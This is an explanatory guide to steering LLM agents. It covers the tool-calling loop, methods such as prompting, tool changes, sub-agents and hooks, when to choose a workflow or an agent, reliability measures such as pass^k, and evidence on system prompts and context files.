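# How to steer LLM agents: instructions, plans, tools, context, sub-agents, branches and review

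## What it means to steer an agent, and the ways to do it

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool can be anything software can do, such as a web search, a database lookup or a command on a computer. After each result, the model chooses what to do next or stops. People use agents for tasks such as writing software, analyzing data and handling customers' requests. Unlike ordinary automation, an agent does not follow a sequence of steps written beforehand. A program whose code fixes the steps and calls the model only within them is called a workflow.

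Steering an agent means influencing which steps it takes without dictating every one. *Using State Machines to Orchestrate Multi-Agent Systems* (Erik, 2025) explains that this is needed for complex tasks with no established process, where the agent must find its own route but the developer still wants it to stay within certain bounds. Researchers also use "steering" to mean editing a model's internal activations while it computes, a different technique that steering an agent doesn't involve.

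### The agent loop

A library assistant makes a small enough example. The demonstration agent in Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*, a post from the makers of a toolkit for building agents, renews books for library users. It has five tools: one fetches the user's card number, one lists the books the user has out, one looks up whether a book is active or recalled, one renews a book and one sends a confirmation. Suppose a user asks it to renew a novel. A good run would go like this:

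1. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles the context: all the text the model receives for one call. So far that means the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which stand at the start), the descriptions of the five tools and the user's request.
2. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, naming the status lookup as the tool and the novel as its argument. The model cannot look anything up itself. All it has done is write text in a format that the harness recognizes.
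3. The harness runs the lookup, gets the answer "active", and appends both the call and the answer to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and asks for the user's card number. The harness fetches it and appends it.
5. The model asks for a 30-day renewal under that card number, and after that for a confirmation email. Each request takes another round.
6. The model writes a reply to the user with no tool call in it, and the harness ends the loop.

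The loop itself doesn't enforce this order. If the model had issued the renewal call first, the harness would have run it, whether or not the book had been recalled.

Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, write the loop as three equations, for the simple case of one tool call per turn:

$$(r_t, k_t, x_t) = \pi_{LLM}(c_t)$$

$$o_t = E(k_t, x_t)$$

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus (r_t, k_t, x_t, o_t)$$

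Here $c_t$ is the context at turn $t$. The model, $\pi_{LLM}$, turns that context into response text $r_t$, a choice of tool $k_t$ and arguments $x_t$ for the tool. $E$ is the part of the harness that executes the call, and $o_t$ is the output. The sign $\oplus$ means "append", so the next context is the old one plus the response, the tool call and the result. This context is the agent's only memory of what it has done, unless the developer adds another store.

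Because this rule only appends, the context grows every turn, and the model rereads all of it on each call. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and providers generally charge by the token. Take a run that starts with 2,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 per turn. The twentieth call reads 21,000 tokens, and the twenty calls together read 230,000. Forty calls would read 860,000, nearly four times as many tokens for twice as many calls. Erik estimated that, at February 2025 prices, a single call to a mid-range Anthropic model with 100,000 to 200,000 tokens of context cost 30 to 60 cents and took 10 to 20 seconds, and that a long run cost 5 to 10 dollars.

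A prompt cache reduces this cost. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of the context and charges less for rereading it, as long as the beginning hasn't changed since the last call. Appending to the context therefore keeps the discount, but editing the system prompt halfway through a run loses it, and several ways of steering an agent involve such edits.

The context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, also sets a hard limit. Problems can start well below that limit. A wrong result stays in the context along with the right ones, and the model builds on it at every later turn. *Agentic Systems*, a textbook chapter, lists this danger among the basic constraints on agents, alongside the cost of tokens and the time that tool calls take.

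### Predictability and autonomy

An agent is predictable when similar inputs lead to similar behavior, and autonomous to the extent that it chooses its own path. Developers want both, but the loop makes it hard to have them together.

Steering an agent is difficult partly because its model's output varies by chance. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) describes the "inherent unpredictability" of language models. A model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and lowering it makes the output more consistent. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that should reproduce the same output if everything else stays the same, but it seldom does. For example, two library users will phrase the same request differently, and a seed doesn't prevent the output from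 varying with the wording.

The loop then magnifies small differences. If the model starts with a different lookup, the second context is different, so the second choice may be different too, and so on through the run. Two runs can diverge at every choice left to the model. A developer can prevent this by hard-coding a choice, but then the agent can't choose differently when it should.

Strands Agents tested five versions of a library assistant, running each through six scenarios 100 times. In five scenarios the user wanted to renew a book, with complications such as a recalled book or a wrong card number. In the sixth, the user asked which books they had out. One version, a fixed workflow for renewals, passed 96.6% of the renewal runs but failed 98% of the runs with the simple question, because it had no step for answering questions. Another version was an agent with all five tools, whose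 only guidance was to act as a helpful librarian. It answered the question correctly in 94% of runs but failed all 500 renewal runs.

The 98% reflects that particular workflow more than workflows in general. A first step that sorted questions from renewals would have fixed most of those runs, as the post concedes, though a request that mixed the two would then need another path. The trade-off is also not fixed. A third version kept the free-running agent and added hooks, pieces of code that the harness runs at set moments, such as just before a tool call, and that can advise the agent or block the call. It passed all 600 runs, including the question. The makers of the hooks wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so a perfect score is unsurprising. Still, the result illustrates that a developer can control a few critical steps and leave the others to the agent.

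It also matters whether each step has to be predictable or only the result. In the post about Infer's platform, Erik calls the company's data-analysis agents "locally unstable, but globally stable": individual steps vary, but the agents tend to arrive at a good solution because they can use a statistical score after each step to see whether they are getting closer. This is a builder's impression, without measurements. That kind of stability suits a task where only the final model counts, but it would not be enough for a library agent, because renewing a recalled book is a fault even if the conversation ends well.

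Terlson (2025), in *Building Multi-agent Systems with Finite State Machines*, thinks that better model performance alone will not make an agent's behavior predictable or controllable. That seems right, at least for rules that the developer sets. Even a very capable model cannot apply this library's 30-day cap on renewals unless its context or tools provide that limit.

### Nine methods

Erik's 2025 post lists nine common techniques for steering an agent. It also says that a developer can instruct the agent, change its environment or change the agent itself, but it does not sort the nine techniques into these three categories. The equations make sorting them fairly easy, since one can check which part of the loop each technique changes.

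| Acts on | Method | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | Prompting | Words the prompt so that it guides how the agent reasons about the task and solves it |
| The instructions | Changing the system prompt | Replaces or refines the developer's instructions when the run reaches a new stage |
| The instructions | Planning | Adds a step that lays out a sequence of actions before the work starts, often with revisions on the way |
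| The instructions | Reflection | Asks the agent, or a separate reviewer, to judge the output, and sends the verdict back so that the agent can improve it |
| The surroundings | Changing the tools | Adds or withdraws tools according to the stage of the run |
| The surroundings | Changing the history | Presents earlier steps in full, in short or not at all |
| The surroundings | Sub-agents | Lets the agent delegate particular tasks to specialized agents that work within strict limits |
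| The surroundings | Branching | Lets the agent work on side questions in separate copies of the context |
| The agent itself | Changing the model settings | Alters a setting such as temperature, or switches to another model |

The four methods that act on the instructions all put directions for the model into $c_t$ as text. A plan is a set of instructions that the agent may have written for itself, and a reviewer's complaint is added as another message.

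The methods that act on the surroundings change what the model has to work with. Removing a tool shrinks the set that $k_t$ can come from. Changing the history suspends the append-only rule. Erik's framework is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and has rules for which state may follow. The opening post of *Using State Machines to Orchestrate Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how the framework keeps a stack of every exchange with the model, a tool, another agent or the user. Before each model call, the harness rebuilds the context from that stack, so a long search result can appear in full at one stage and as a single line later.

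A sub-agent is another tool in the notation that Piriyakulkij and colleagues use to compare two ways of giving agents reusable know-how. The main agent supplies $x_t$, a separate loop runs with its own context, and only that loop's last response comes back as $o_t$. A branch instead starts from a copy of the main context, $c_t$, and nothing that happens in the branch is added to the main context.

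The remaining method acts on the agent itself and is the only one of the nine that changes $\pi_{LLM}$. The developer either adjusts a finished model or replaces it with another. The list does not include training the model, which would change it more deeply.

Some of these placements are debatable, especially that of the system prompt. Erik says that changing it in a way changes the "nature" of the agent, and counts it as part of the agent's definition, along with the tools and the model settings. This grouping is natural for a programmer. In *Hugin*, the framework Erik later released (Erik, 2026), all three are in one configuration, and the harness can switch all three together when the agent moves from planning to carrying out the plan. But the same model reads both the old and new prompts and may disregard either, which is a practical reason to group the system prompt with the instructions.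 Planning and reflection are also mixed cases, because a sub-agent can do the planning or the reviewing, and in Erik's account a plan need not come from a language model.

Sorting the methods into three kinds is useful mainly because each kind fails differently. An instruction makes some behavior more likely but does not guarantee it. Erik calls prompting the most common method and also the "roughest and least predictable". In Strands Agents' test, the version of the library assistant with a short summary of the rules in its system prompt still failed 13 of the 100 runs with a recalled book. A change to the agent's surroundings can make some behavior impossible. For example, an agent without a renewal tool cannot renew books. But the developer then has to be right about what the agent will need at each stage, because an agent can often work around a clumsy instruction but not a missing tool.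 A change of model affects all later decisions, including the good ones, so it is a blunt way to correct one habit.

Hooks are not among the nine, but they have since become important enough that the Strands Agents documentation page *Steering* uses "steering" only for this kind of guidance, which reaches the agent just before a tool call or just after a response. Hooks belong to two of the groups, because a hook that returns advice gives an instruction, though later than a system prompt would, and a hook that blocks a call changes what the agent can do.

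Few agents need all of these methods. For simpler uses, Erik considers a static setup sufficient, with the same system prompt and tools throughout the run. Agents use the other methods as runs get longer and tool use gets more complicated, often several at once. For example, Erik's sub-agents get new tools, a refined system prompt and a different view of their history once they have identified the type of problem.

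## Deciding how much freedom the task needs

Before choosing steering methods, a developer has to decide how much freedom to give the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), which distinguished workflows from agents, recommends the simplest solution that works. For many applications, that is a single model call with retrieved documents and a few examples in the prompt.

For a task that needs more than one call, the options are a workflow, an agent with a static setup, or an agent that the harness steers during the run. Steering during the run can add freedom, but it often removes some at a particular moment, for example by withholding a payment tool until the agent has looked up the order.

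Developers can also mix these options. Code can run the overall procedure and hand one open-ended stage to an agent. *Determinism Injection* (Wensel, 2026) describes the reverse, in which the model runs the procedure and ordinary programs look up information, change state and write records. Wensel's reason is that a model loses accuracy and focus if it has to search 100 files for a single fact.

### Four questions about the task

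If a developer can write down the steps of a task, code can carry them out the same way every time. *Building an internal agent* describes colleagues who often forgot to mark a proposed code change as merged in the company's chat channel. A program can do that chore without any judgment, and the post argues that some problems are "vastly simpler, cheaper, and faster to solve with software". *A more efficient use of AI* (2026) makes the same case for many business tasks, where a program can call the model only at set points and smaller models are then good enough. The developer must know beforehand what to build, but coding agents can help write the program, so better models also make workflows cheaper to build.

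A workflow can handle differently worded inputs fairly easily, because one model call can turn them all into the same few fields. Requests that need different actions are harder because each kind needs its own path, and five independent yes-or-no conditions already allow 32 combinations.

How much freedom an agent should have depends partly on whether its mistakes can be undone. A bad search wastes a few seconds, but a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. This is better judged for each action than for the whole task, since a developer can let an agent read freely and still require a check before every write.

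When a program can test the result quickly, the agent can fail and try again, and its route hardly matters. sklar.rocks' *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues this for software, where the result has to be exact but there are many correct ways to reach it. The argument holds only if the test is good and failed attempts do no damage. Many tasks have no such test. For example, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of an insurance agent may learn of an error only when it costs money or delays a patient's approval.

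A workflow suits a task when the procedure is known and mistakes would be serious. An agent is a better fit when the procedure is unknown, mistakes would be minor, and there is a good test. The choice is harder when the procedure is unknown but ends in an irreversible action. In that case, the agent can investigate and propose an action, and a person or a piece of code can decide whether to take it.

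### A refund desk

The refund desk of an online shop, for example, has a known procedure: find the order, check that it is within the return period, work out the amount and pay. Customers word their requests differently, but the desk always needs the same facts. Refunds are hard to recover, and staff can check afterwards whether the right customer got the right sum.

A workflow fits this well. One model call sorts the message into a refund request, a technical problem or a general question, which Anthropic calls routing. Another call extracts the order number and the reason. Code does the rest, and a person gets any request with missing or contradictory facts. It is worth keeping the arithmetic in code. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in simulated customer service and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most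 common violation across all of them.

Suppose the desk gets 1,000 requests and the workflow covers 800 of them. It handles 99% of those correctly, so it makes 8 errors, and it passes the other 200 to staff. An agent that takes all 1,000 and gets 90% right makes 100 errors, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The agent is the better choice only if the staff time for 200 requests costs more than the agent's 92 extra errors would.

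A workflow becomes less suitable if the same customers also want to exchange one item, return another and correct an address in one conversation. Anthropic counts customer support among the most promising uses of agents, because it combines conversation with information and actions from several systems. A workflow fails when a request needs a path its designer left out, as the Strands library workflow did on a simple question. An agent with a static setup makes sense here, provided that the refund tool itself checks the order and calculates the amount, so that the agent cannot pay a wrong sum whatever arguments it supplies.

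### A data investigation

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, gives an example of a task that needs a lot of freedom. An employee asks which remote-work tools engineering teams are adopting, and whether any of them correlate with the company's own productivity figures. The agent searches the web and queries the internal database in parallel. The adoption data turn out to be too general, so it searches again for engineering teams and runs new queries that compare adoption dates with changes in productivity. The example is an illustration rather than a measured run, but it shows why a workflow would struggle with this task, since nobody could have written the second round of queries before seeing the results of the first.

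Mistakes here do little harm as long as the agent can only read the database, but its results are hard to check. A query can run without errors and still compare the wrong teams, and a correlation may come from something else that changed in the same quarter. The developer can let the agent choose its own queries but require it to list them in the final answer, so that an analyst can rerun them.

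A static setup is enough to start with for this investigation. In general, it is enough when the same instructions and tools suit every stage of the run, the history stays short enough for the model to use well, and the tools or a person enforce any rule the agent must never break. The agent also has to pass its tests often enough. If it doesn't, a static setup is not enough, even when the other conditions hold.

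The guide advises against using a single agent when the answer must be perfect on the first try every time, and suggests several cooperating agents for the highest accuracy. Using several agents may raise the success rate, but extra model calls cannot guarantee success every time. A step that must always be right should be handled in code or approved by a person.

### Measuring a baseline

A baseline is the success rate of the simplest version, which developers can use to judge whether anything more complicated is worth building. To measure it, the developer collects real requests, including awkward ones, writes down the correct outcome for each, and runs every request several times. The developer should also put the same requests through the existing process, whether that is staff or software. In Pan and colleagues' survey, only 39% of deployed systems had been compared with a non-agent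 alternative, and the developers of another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed.

The 2024 benchmark tau-bench is a useful model for such a test. Its retail part has 115 tasks in a fictional shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. *CAST* (2026) counts 15 tools, seven of which can change records. A second language model plays the customer. The agent can take any steps to complete a task. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a run succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the correct one and the agent's replies contain the required information.

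An average over such runs can hide a lot. A refund desk serves the same kind of request all day, so the developer also needs to know how often the agent gets it right every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at the same task. If $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$ and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}$$

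An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or 43%. Other agents with the same average success can have a much higher pass^8. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures this difference by dividing pass^k by average success. The last column gives this ratio for $k = 8$.

| Success rate on each task | Average | pass^8 | pass^8 ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% | 0.48 |
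| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% | 0.65 |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

For a 90% average, the lowest possible pass^8 is 43%, which occurs when every request has the same success rate. Uneven success rates give a higher pass^8 because each rate is raised to the eighth power before averaging. The rows also need different fixes. If one kind of request always fails, the developer can send that kind to a person. If every kind fails now and then, no single kind can be diverted, so each run needs a check.

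The true success rates are unknown, so developers estimate pass^k from $n$ attempts with $c$ successes. The standard estimate for one task is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With nine successes in ten attempts, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts avoid the failure, so the estimated chance of passing all eight is 20%. A tenth success would have raised it to 100%. Because one task gives so little information, the estimate is useful only as an average over many tasks. An agent with a 69% success rate still passes eight attempts in a row about one time in twenty, so eight straight successes are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem.

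The tests can be wrong as well. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted tau-bench to Japanese and found that about 10% of its airline and retail tasks were invalid, even after earlier corrections. In some, the customer's instructions didn't settle which of several payment cards to use, yet only one card counted as correct. The scoring also left out runs that kept ending in an empty reply or a malformed tool call. As a result, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, compared with 28.7% when those runs counted as failures. Developers can avoid both problems in their own tests by reading the failed runs and counting every crash the agent causes as a failure.

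Each test case should come in several wordings. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents generally coped with tool faults such as timeouts, but some were much more sensitive than others to harmless rephrasing, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that decisions to deploy an agent can change with the sample of tasks and the choice of judge, so a narrow win on one test set is a poor reason to choose a design. *Lost in Simulation* also concludes that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

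### How errors add up over a run

Pass^k concerns repeated runs, but errors also accumulate within a single run. If a run needs $N$ steps, each step is right with probability $p$, and nothing repairs a mistake, the run succeeds with probability $p^N$. A twenty-step run therefore succeeds 82% of the time when each step is right 99% of the time, and 36% of the time when each step is right 95% of the time. For 90% of twenty-step runs to succeed, each step must be right about 99.5% of the time.

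This is a strong argument for moving known steps into code. If tested code handles fifteen of the twenty steps without error and the model gets each of the other five right 95% of the time, the run succeeds 77% of the time.

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. They can do better by noticing an error message and trying again. An agent that catches and repairs half its mistakes raises its success rate from 95% to 97.5% per step, and from 36% to 60% over twenty steps. But one mistake can also lead to more. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, retells how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played an old Pokémon game in which a thirsty guard wants lemonade. The model spent many hours looking for tea, which the guard wants in a later remake. This one false belief led to a long series of wasted steps, each reasonable given the belief.

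### What deployed systems do

Teams that use agents mostly keep the runs short. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and 86 of the survey responses described systems in production or pilot use. About 68% of these systems ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. If each step had a 95% chance of being correct, 77% of five-step runs and 60% of ten-step runs would reach that person without an error.

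Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams prompted an off-the-shelf model and did no training of their own. Sixteen used a structured workflow. For example, one system that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but an agent works freely inside each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without a set path, in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with rigorous automated checks. Many of the "agents" in the study are therefore workflows by Anthropic's definition, or mixtures of workflows and agents.

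The teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One incident-response agent writes bug reports for engineers and cannot change the live system. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' recommendation to demand more reliability as autonomy increases. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

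These figures describe what teams chose, not what works best. The study covers systems that had already reached users, so it cannot show that fixed sequences were the reason they did. The researchers found many of the participants through their own networks. The interviews date from when Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 were current, and those models are now several generations old.

### How stronger models have moved the boundary

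In 2024 a fixed procedure could beat agents even at fixing software bugs. Agentless, a system by Xia and colleagues, followed the same stages for every bug: narrow the search from files to functions to lines, write several candidate fixes, then run tests and pick one. It solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, at about 70 cents each. No open-source agent at the time did better. Drawing on research from that period, Sypherd and Belle similarly judged language models poor planners and advised developers to write the plan by hand when the task stays the same.

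Coding agents have since improved greatly. *Prompts to Pipelines* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026. That benchmark uses a different selection of bug reports, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the selection can hardly explain most of the gap. Software is also the most favorable case for an agent, because the agent can run the tests and undo its edits.

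Progress in customer service is more uneven. Claude Fable 5 averaged 99.4% on the telecom tasks in Yano and colleagues' Japanese benchmark, 90.7% on the airline tasks and 84.5% on the retail tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the successor to tau-bench, adds tasks in which the agent must find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents. On the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, the top score for the banking version of these tasks is 51.3%.

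Consistency has improved less than average success. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found only small gains in overall reliability. Their measure of consistent outcomes makes the trend look somewhat worse than it is for a developer, because it scores each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. A model that always fails a task scores a perfect 1, and if it improves to succeeding half the time, its score falls to 0. Still, a developer who needs the same answer every time cannot assume that a more capable model will provide it. In their tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

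Some developers conclude that reliability has to come from code. The blogger brian compares building on prompts to using a programming language whose statements are only suggestions, and wants explicit transitions between states, with validation at checkpoints. This makes a system easier to test because developers can examine each part separately. But fixed steps also introduce faults. Kokalas (2026), in *The Deterministic Spine*, moved a coding agent's repetitive steps, such as setup, validation and merging, into scripts. The completion rate rose from 64.7% to 70.1%, while the median cost per job rose from $11.81 to $16.83. The jobs before and after differed, so neither change can be attributed to the scripts alone. Some of the waste is visible in the logs. One script deleted a working folder that a later script needed, so 20 jobs had to repeat their setup and validation. Kokalas had also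 kept the old instructions as a fallback, so the agents still did much of the work that the scripts already handled.

Breunig describes the developer's job as knowing when to be deterministic and when to be probabilistic, which seems right. He doubts that better models will make clear instructions unnecessary, since capable people misunderstand each other too. In 2024 many developers needed fixed steps because the model could not work out the steps itself. A current model often can, and the remaining reasons to fix a step are that it enforces a rule, moves money, has to leave an audit trail, or costs less to run in code. A new model can need more fixed steps or fewer. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because a newer one broke their system, so developers need to measure the baseline again with each new model.

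## Writing the standing instructions

Some instructions apply to every task an agent takes on. A developer can put them in the system prompt, which the model reads on every call, or in a context file of project instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads when a session starts. People who build an agent write its system prompt, but people who use a ready-made coding agent seldom change that prompt and describe their project in a context file instead. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60,000 open-source projects have such a file.

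### What to include

The developer writes these instructions without knowing what the next request will be, so they should cover only what is true of all requests. The online shop from the previous section, once it lets an agent handle whole conversations, might start with these:

| Part | Example for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Settle everything the customer raises about their orders. |
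| Limits | Refund only to the original payment method. Discuss only this customer's orders. |
| When to stop | Stop when you have completed each request or passed it to staff, and tell the customer which. |
| When to ask | Look up orders without asking. Before a refund or a change of address, state the details and wait for a yes. |
| Facts the agent cannot discover | The warehouse records returns overnight, so an item returned today still shows as missing. |

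The goal describes an outcome and leaves the steps to the agent.

Developers often don't tell an agent when to stop and when to ask. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its newest models, warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For unsupervised work, OpenAI advises stating what result the agent should complete and which decisions need the user. Its sample prompt has the agent stop only if the scope changes significantly, the agent is blocked, the user needs to make a decision, or the next action is destructive or irreversible.

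OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, written for an earlier model, sets the agent's permissions by type of request. If the user asks for a review or an explanation, the agent reports back without changing anything. If the user asks for a fix, the agent can edit local files and run harmless tests without asking, but it needs confirmation for purchases, destructive actions and changes to outside systems.

An agent can also stop too early because its context is nearly full. If the harness will summarize older history automatically, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, suggests telling the agent this so that it has no reason to wrap up early.

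The same guide recommends giving the reason for a rule. "Never use ellipses" covers only one punctuation mark. If the prompt adds that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud, the model can also avoid other things the program would read badly. A simple test of a prompt's clarity is to show it to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague is confused, the model probably will be too.

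For agents that handle money, Anthropic also recommends instructing the model never to send a payment itself. The instruction cannot enforce this, so a person should still approve every call to a tool that can move money.

### Too vague, too rigid and about right

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives a real example of a rule that was too rigid. The system prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to tell the model to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. The current version tells it to match the surrounding code. In shortened form, with a vague version for comparison:

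| Version | Instruction | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague | Comment the code as appropriate. | The agent follows general habits, which may not be this project's. |
| Too rigid | Write no comments by default, and never more than one line. | A complicated function goes unexplained, even in a project that explains such functions at length. |
| About right | Match the surrounding code in its comments, names and style. | The agent reads nearby files and adapts to each project. |

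The last version works because it sets a standard the agent can check for itself. It also relies on a capable model. Anthropic knew the old rule was sometimes wrong, but accepted this because earlier models wrote so many incorrect comments without it.

Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes the same two risks for instructions in general. If they are too specific, the model follows them even when it should change course, and if they are too vague, it fills the gaps with common industry practice. Rigid wording is still right for a rule without exceptions. For example, the instruction for the library's 30-day cap on renewals should specify "30 days", because "a reasonable period" would leave the agent to choose the length.

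### What to remove for newer models

Prompts tend to grow because developers add a line when they see a failure and have little reason to delete it later. OpenAI and Anthropic now advise removing instructions that compensated for the weaknesses of older models. The examples below come from OpenAI's two guides and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

| Instruction to cut or soften | Reason | Model |
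|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | The model is already more concise by default. | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Rules stated more than once | Repeating "ask first" can cause requests for approval of safe actions. | GPT-5.6 |
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" | The model overuses the tool. "Use this tool when..." is enough. | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Orders to verify the work | The model already checks its work well, and the order makes it check too much. | Claude Opus 5 |
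| Orders to answer without deliberating | They do not stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above. A lower effort setting does the job better. | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5 and saw no measurable loss in its coding tests. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding runs, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15%, while cutting tokens by 41 to 66% and cost by 33 to 67%. These are the companies' own tests on unpublished tasks, and a coding test may miss some of what a prompt was meant to do. For example, badly judged code comments would not make a program fail.

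The advice also differs between models. OpenAI recommends asking GPT-6.2 to verify that it has finished, while Anthropic recommends deleting a similar instruction for Opus 5. Not every release requires a rewrite. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, prompts written for Fable 5 should work unchanged. OpenAI describes a sensible procedure for revising prompts, which is to start from a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions at a time, and rerun the same tests.

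Developers who move to GPT-6.2 should also check where their instructions appear in the input. OpenAI's interface now places text from the separate instructions field after the rest of the input, where the prompt cache cannot reuse it. OpenAI advises putting standing instructions in a developer message at the start of the input.

### Whether context files help

Independent researchers have tested context files more openly than the companies have tested their system prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of coding agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, on two sets of tasks. The first set was the 300 bug reports of SWE-bench Lite. The second had 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file. On both sets, the agents worked without a context file and with one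 generated by a model. On the second set, they also worked with the developers' own file. Code counted as working if it passed tests that the agents could not see.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three changes were small enough to be due to chance. Cost rose by over 20% on average, which was a much clearer effect.

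The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for at least some of the extra cost. Project overviews, which are commonly included, did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer, because it searched for a context file that was already in its context and reread it.

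The study's design gave the files little chance to raise the success rate. The 138 tasks came with detailed, standardized descriptions, so the agents had few gaps to fill. The tests checked what the code did, so code that broke the project's conventions could still pass. The projects were also all in Python, which models handle well. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project doesn't already document. Anthropic similarly advises devoting most of a context file to a project's "gotchas", such as a rule that all type definitions go in a single file.

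*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compares ways of giving an agent its context. It covers 288 runs on 17 tasks from three Python projects, with three attempts at each task under each condition.

| Context supplied | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 59% |
| The whole context file, in the prompt | 56% | 57% |
| Separate files that the agent could open when needed | 56% | 53% |

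These differences could easily be due to chance. Delivery also isn't the only difference in the last row, because in two of the projects the separate files held at least ten times as much text as the context file.

Khatri examined the runs that almost passed. In one task, a program had to renew its login tokens before they expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure instead. Other runs failed because of a wrongly connected check or a subtle bug. The agents had the facts they needed but made mistakes in design or execution, which a context file could hardly have prevented. When Khatri repeated two of these tasks under all three conditions, adding context never turned a failure into a pass.

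The context file for opshin, a compiler, warned that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes, and this line seemed to make Claude Code run the full set less often. It did so an average of 3.67 times per run without any context, 2.44 times with the context file and 1.67 times with the separate files. The average run shortened from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri found this only when exploring the results afterwards, in a handful of tasks from one project, and Codex showed no such saving. The warning is still a good example of what to include, because an agent can otherwise learn how long the tests take only by waiting for them to finish.

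The study is too small to rule out a modest effect on success. Khatri estimates that a comparison with 17 tasks would miss even a 30-point effect about 40% of the time, and that an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect requires about 120 to 200 tasks. Most shops and software teams have far fewer test cases, so they cannot tell whether a new sentence in the prompt raised success by a few points, though they can often see whether the agent followed it.

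Instructions change how an agent works more reliably than they affect whether it succeeds. Telling an agent to use uv immediately changes which tool it uses, but doesn't make it better at finding bugs. These changes can save money, as the slow-test warning did, or waste it on unneeded searches and tests.

Success does depend on instructions when the agent must follow rules it could not have guessed. The library assistant, for example, failed every renewal run until it had the rules. Such rules are rare in a coding benchmark but make up nearly all of a refund policy.

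### Whether the agent keeps following an instruction

An agent told to use uv makes that decision once, perhaps repeating it once or twice, but other rules apply repeatedly within a run. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, studied such a rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The rule, given in the context file, was to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Without this instruction, the agent never wrote the comment.

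McMillan varied four features of the files:

- The length of the context file, from 25 to 500 lines.
- The position of the instruction, from the top of the file to the bottom.
- The number of files: one, two, or two plus a further file in each of two folders.
- Whether a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions.

Length, position, number of files and contradiction had no detectable effect on compliance. The agent complied in about 60 to 68% of functions in the main comparisons. There is fairly strong evidence that length and contradiction made no difference within the tested range, but effects smaller than about 6 points remain possible for position and number of files.

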